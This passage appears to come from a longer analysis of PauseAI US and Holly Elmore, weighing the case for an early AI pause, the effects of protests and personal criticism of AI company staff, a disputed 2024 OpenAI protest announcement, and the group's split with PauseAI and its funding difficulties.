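Elmore's comparison with braking at a cliff edge applies here. She also argues that a late pause would be fragile, because anyone who broke it might reach superintelligence in a single step. Campaigners cannot know how long it will take to win a pause, so she thinks they would be foolish to wait for the perfect moment. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she added that the case for waiting undermines itself, because if today's models are too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, they are also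 too weak to show how near the danger is.

Barnett gives another reason to act early. Developers may need 10,000 or more chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and after training a dangerous one, they cannot prove to other countries that they have deleted every copy. A government that waited too long would have to control the use of such a model as well as the training of new ones.

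One alternative to pausing now is for AI companies to commit to pausing later if necessary. Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic undertook to test its models and pause if it found them too dangerous. Campaigners can win such commitments before the danger arrives, but someone still has to recognise the danger when it does. Elmore called these commitments better than nothing, but she thinks the tests could miss dangerous abilities and doubts that a company that paused would know what to change before resuming.

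Belrose's complaint about GPT-4 is much weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers could study today's far more capable frontier models during a pause. But the same progress has used up part of the safety margin that Elmore wanted, and nobody can measure how much is left. Pausing now would delay the benefits of better AI for an unneeded margin if the danger is still far away, but even the smaller jump in the example could be too large if the danger is close.

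## Do its protests and moral criticism cost AI safety allies and credibility?

Someone who thinks a pause is wise and workable may still want PauseAI US to stop campaigning for one. Some critics say that protests make AI companies less willing to work with safety researchers, or make the cause look foolish to officials and the public. Others say that Elmore's attacks on individuals drive away people who would otherwise support a pause.

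The group protests less than it used to. Elmore has moved from San Francisco to Washington and told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), that the group now focuses on connecting voters with their representatives. This makes the complaint about protests less important than it was in 2023 and the complaint about personal attacks more important.

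### Will companies stop working with safety researchers?

Many safety researchers can study the most advanced models only if the companies that own them agree. When Elmore began campaigning, people warned her that companies would stop cooperating if anyone in AI safety was hostile to them.

In the 2023 debate, Elmore replied with examples from animal advocacy. One animal charity, the Humane League, attacked the meat producer Tyson Foods on social media while another, the Good Food Institute, celebrated Tyson's investment in a company growing meat without animals. More radical activists break into farms at night and film the conditions. Elmore argued that companies make concessions to moderate groups because the alternative is worse for them. She thought public pressure could help safety researchers in the same way, because outside testers would worry less about losing access to the models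 if companies needed them to reassure the public.

Safety researchers may have more to lose than animal charities, because some of them cannot do their work without the models. Elmore considers that dependence a reason to campaign. She argues that people who rely on a company for a salary or for access tend to adopt its view of the problem, and she told Shapira that only regulators with real power over the companies can fix this. Such regulation is a reasonable long-term aim, but it does not help a researcher who needs access now.

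The warnings Elmore heard were predictions, and the heads of the companies have since moved closer to the campaigners' position. *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it. Days earlier, a former Anthropic employee had caused a public outcry by saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The timing fits Elmore's view that companies respond to pressure, but this pressure came from a former employee, not a protest.

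*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a similar case, in which Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 Pro model after the British group published an open letter about Google's safety commitments. The group cannot show that its letter was the reason, but Google did cooperate with outside testers after campaigners criticised it, and PauseAI's critics had predicted the opposite.

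### Do protests make the cause look unserious?

When someone on the EA Forum asked for criticisms of PauseAI, one critic complained of "juvenile stunts" that made everyone in AI safety look less serious, and said that protesters called Altman and Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, the critic cited a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "reckless". The critic conceded that they might have misremembered, but still thought the chants would look ridiculous to people who knew little about AI. Another participant thought "reckless" was mild by the standards of ordinary protests.

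A critic compared AI policy to professional football. When an amateur joins a trained team that is scoring goals, the critic argued, the professionals look worse to their opponents and must spend energy guarding against the amateur's mistakes. A supporter of the protests answered that the professional side had no strikers, because nobody on it was really trying to score. The critic called this completely false but could not say more, and the supporter replied that the secrecy was part of the problem.

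The worry about amateurs has some basis. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a campaigner who started as a PauseAI volunteer recalls spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and then being "woeful" at the first meeting with a politician's aide. The campaigner blames a lack of support for newcomers. Training can fix that, and PauseAI US now trains volunteers before sending them to Congress.

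A third critic argued that the protesters were copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that made it credible. The critic compared blocking an AI company's doors over the risk of extinction to staging a climate protest in the mid-nineteenth century. This objection has weakened now that AI companies' leaders warn of catastrophe, though experts still disagree about how likely one is.

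The AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles challenged Elmore in a friendlier way in a 2023 conversation, which jacobjacob published as *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had attended her protest at Meta with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could not think of anything stronger that he fully believed. By the end of the conversation, he accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but he was not convinced that campaigning for a pause would make the world better. He argued that politics is so chaotic that efforts often have the opposite of their intended effect, and that campaigners get few chances to test their theories.

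Miles also disliked mixing the risk of extinction with complaints about lost jobs or biased software, because an opponent can answer the weakest complaint and appear to have won the whole argument. Elmore replied that a protest has room for only a few words. She wanted people to have accurate ideas about AI, but was not very concerned if their impression was skewed towards danger.

### The OpenAI protest

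A protest at OpenAI on February 12, 2024 tested that attitude to accuracy. Elmore had planned a general protest against the company. In January, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and the press reported that it would work with the Pentagon. Elmore then made ending that work the protest's immediate demand.

Elmore's press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its mission, when it had changed its usage policy. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she explains that she had quoted the charter in an early draft and then began using "charter" for both documents. When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours tracking down copies, added a note about the correction and told the protesters in the group chat that changing a usage policy was much less serious.

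Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought the corrected announcement was still misleading. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) points out that the announced work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still banned using its services to develop weapons. The old policy covered only its public services, so it would not have stopped the company from signing a separate military contract. Samin says he had warned Elmore in January that readers might misunderstand. The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the work involved. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because of the announcement, and he thought they might have stayed away if they had known.

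The word "deceptive" hurt Elmore. She said she had made a stupid mistake, felt terrible about it and had corrected it honourably, and that her first employee would check all public statements from then on. But she rejected Samin's call for the effective altruism (EA) community to set up ways to prevent such mistakes, saying that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need the community's approval.

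In the discussion under Samin's post, a commenter explained, without accusing Elmore of bad faith, why an ordinary reader would assume that the work was military. Elmore replied that she had been too close to the subject to see this and that she regretted the miscommunication. Samin was therefore right about the announcement, and Elmore's correction of the word "charter" did not fix the problem he had raised. His evidence does not show that she meant to deceive anyone. The commenter also urged care because if the public decides that both sides are spinning the facts, it will probably do nothing, which suits the companies.

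### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Elmore's argument from animal advocacy relies on what social scientists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals change how people see its moderates. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, not from radical demands. PauseAI US makes a radical demand but keeps to lawful tactics, so these experiments give its strategy little support.

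Researchers including James Ozden of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25 motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The tactics were again disruptive, and the survey could not rule out other causes for the increased support.

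European protests against genetically modified crops had a goal closer to Elmore's, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. But the protests were not the only cause, because mad cow disease had recently shaken public trust in food regulators. None of this research measured the effects of PauseAI US or of condemning individuals by name.

### Is it wrong to work for an AI company?

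In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. In a long post explaining his decision, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded by calling him a "sellout" and the post "grade A cope". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the introduction to an interview with her, describes how her response made the interviewer, who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, wonder whether that was too forgiving.

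Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had given every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that readers had congratulated him. She thinks explaining why something is wrong does not excuse doing it. She also thinks the criticism can work, because Anthropic needs its staff to believe that they are doing good. Staff feel reassured when someone they admire joins them, she argues, and public disapproval removes some of that reassurance. She doubts that conscientious staff will restrain the company from inside, because by her account Anthropic has twice dropped its safety commitments while a researcher who helped write the first set stayed on.

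Elmore's judgment of the work follows fairly directly from her view of the danger. If a company is gambling with everyone's lives, people should not help it, although someone who believes safety staff reduce the risk could disagree. Her judgments of motive are harder to defend. She told Shapira that Carlsmith had joined because the work was exciting and he "let himself be weak", which she could not know. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US and condemns some company staff himself, but he objects that Elmore sometimes judges people without giving reasons that would persuade a neutral reader. A wrong guess about someone's motives also makes it easy for them to dismiss the stronger criticism of what they did.

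Elmore has gone furthest in suggesting that AI developers could face trials like those of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. *Holly's basilisk* (2026) imagines a disaster that humanity survives and that finally persuades the world to pause. The public would then want justice, and she tells developers, "You're probably going to jail," arguing that they could not save themselves by saying that their work was legal or that somebody else would have done it.

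When Shapira pressed her, she ruled out vigilante justice and said she was not advocating executions. She thought prison would be just but had no particular law in mind. She suggested that people who helped make AI safe might avoid prison. She said she wanted company staff to imagine such a future and leave their jobs now.

Shapira answered that once lawmakers understand the danger, they can ban the work and punish anyone who continues. Others objected that people who expect prison after a pause will fight harder to prevent one, and that safety researchers inside the companies will be less willing to give campaigners evidence. One defender of trials replied that civilised societies use courts to avoid violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment may already apply. This is a good argument for prosecuting people, but a weaker argument for invoking Nuremberg, which many people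 associate with retroactive charges and hangings. If Elmore wants staff to leave, a clear promise of leniency would serve her better than the threat of trials.

### Could this kind of campaigning lead to violence?

The attack on Altman's home in April 2026 made that question urgent. The accused man had used PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the violence and said a handful of commentators were exploiting it to discredit peaceful campaigning. According to Goldman, the man had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he received a firm yes and then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

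Elmore later addressed Nirit Weiss-Blatt's charge that talk of extinction can radicalise people. She told Shapira that if warnings about AI can inspire violence, so can falsely linking her to an attack, and that she had received frightening messages herself. That is a fair complaint about the accusation, but it does not show that the warnings are safe. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, answered more directly, telling Goldman that peaceful organising gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

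The attack shows that an outsider can damage several groups at once, whatever their rules, but it is poor evidence about Elmore's personal criticism.

### Why did PauseAI disown its American namesake?

Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI told its supporters by email that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. PauseAI said it would keep pointing out harmful actions, but it condemned attacks on people's character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. It added that the movement would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table".

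This reflects a disagreement about the people who build AI. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says many of them feel trapped in a race they cannot stop, and the organisation's own chief executive and many of its staff left the industry to campaign. But Elmore had written on her blog in June that everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil". If PauseAI is right, many company staff are potential allies who would welcome a treaty, whereas Elmore's view would imply that politeness only makes it easier for them to stay in their jobs.

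People sympathetic to a pause were divided. Yudkowsky supported the break. One person wrote that they had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they believed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach, and said others had felt the same. But several people who disliked her methods still rejected the new rule. They argued that the public has to judge the character of the people who control dangerous technology, and that actions are the best evidence of it. They thought it absurd to call such judgments a form of violence.

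One commenter proposed that organisations should report what company leaders have done, including breaking promises, and let individuals judge their character. Another thought the real problem was inaccuracy, so campaigners should have to justify their judgments, not stop making them. Either rule would let PauseAI criticise dishonest executives without endorsing Elmore's guesses about their motives. A person can therefore agree with PauseAI's decision even if they think the reason it gave was mistaken.

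Elmore's manner has also put off people who shared her aims. When she posted a fundraising appeal on the EA Forum around the start of 2026, a reader suggested that her angry tone was alienating possible supporters. She accused him of threatening not to care about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone who knew him replied that he had made personal sacrifices to work on the problem and had helped with a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress, which PauseAI US does. Another reader defended her tone, saying it attracts people disillusioned with effective altruism. She says her public attacks bring in donations and recruits. Nobody has published figures showing whether she gains more supporters this way than she loses.

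### Why are funders reluctant?

Elmore's difficulties with one major funder began long before she called Carlsmith a sellout. In 2023 she asked Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to consider campaigning for a pause. She knew the organisation well because it was the main client of her former employer, Rethink Priorities. She told Shapira that its reasons for refusing made no sense, and she now blames the refusal on its ties to Anthropic. Its first chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties create a possible conflict of interest but do not prove why the funder refused. Elmore has also said that funders turned her down because they disliked protests, which would explain the refusal without any conflict of interest.

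Some people discussing the September email suspected that PauseAI also wanted to reassure funders who disliked PauseAI US. If so, Elmore's reputation had made it harder for another pause group to raise money. Her reputation has not put off every funder, since the Future of Life Institute was listing its grant to her group six months after her attack on Carlsmith.
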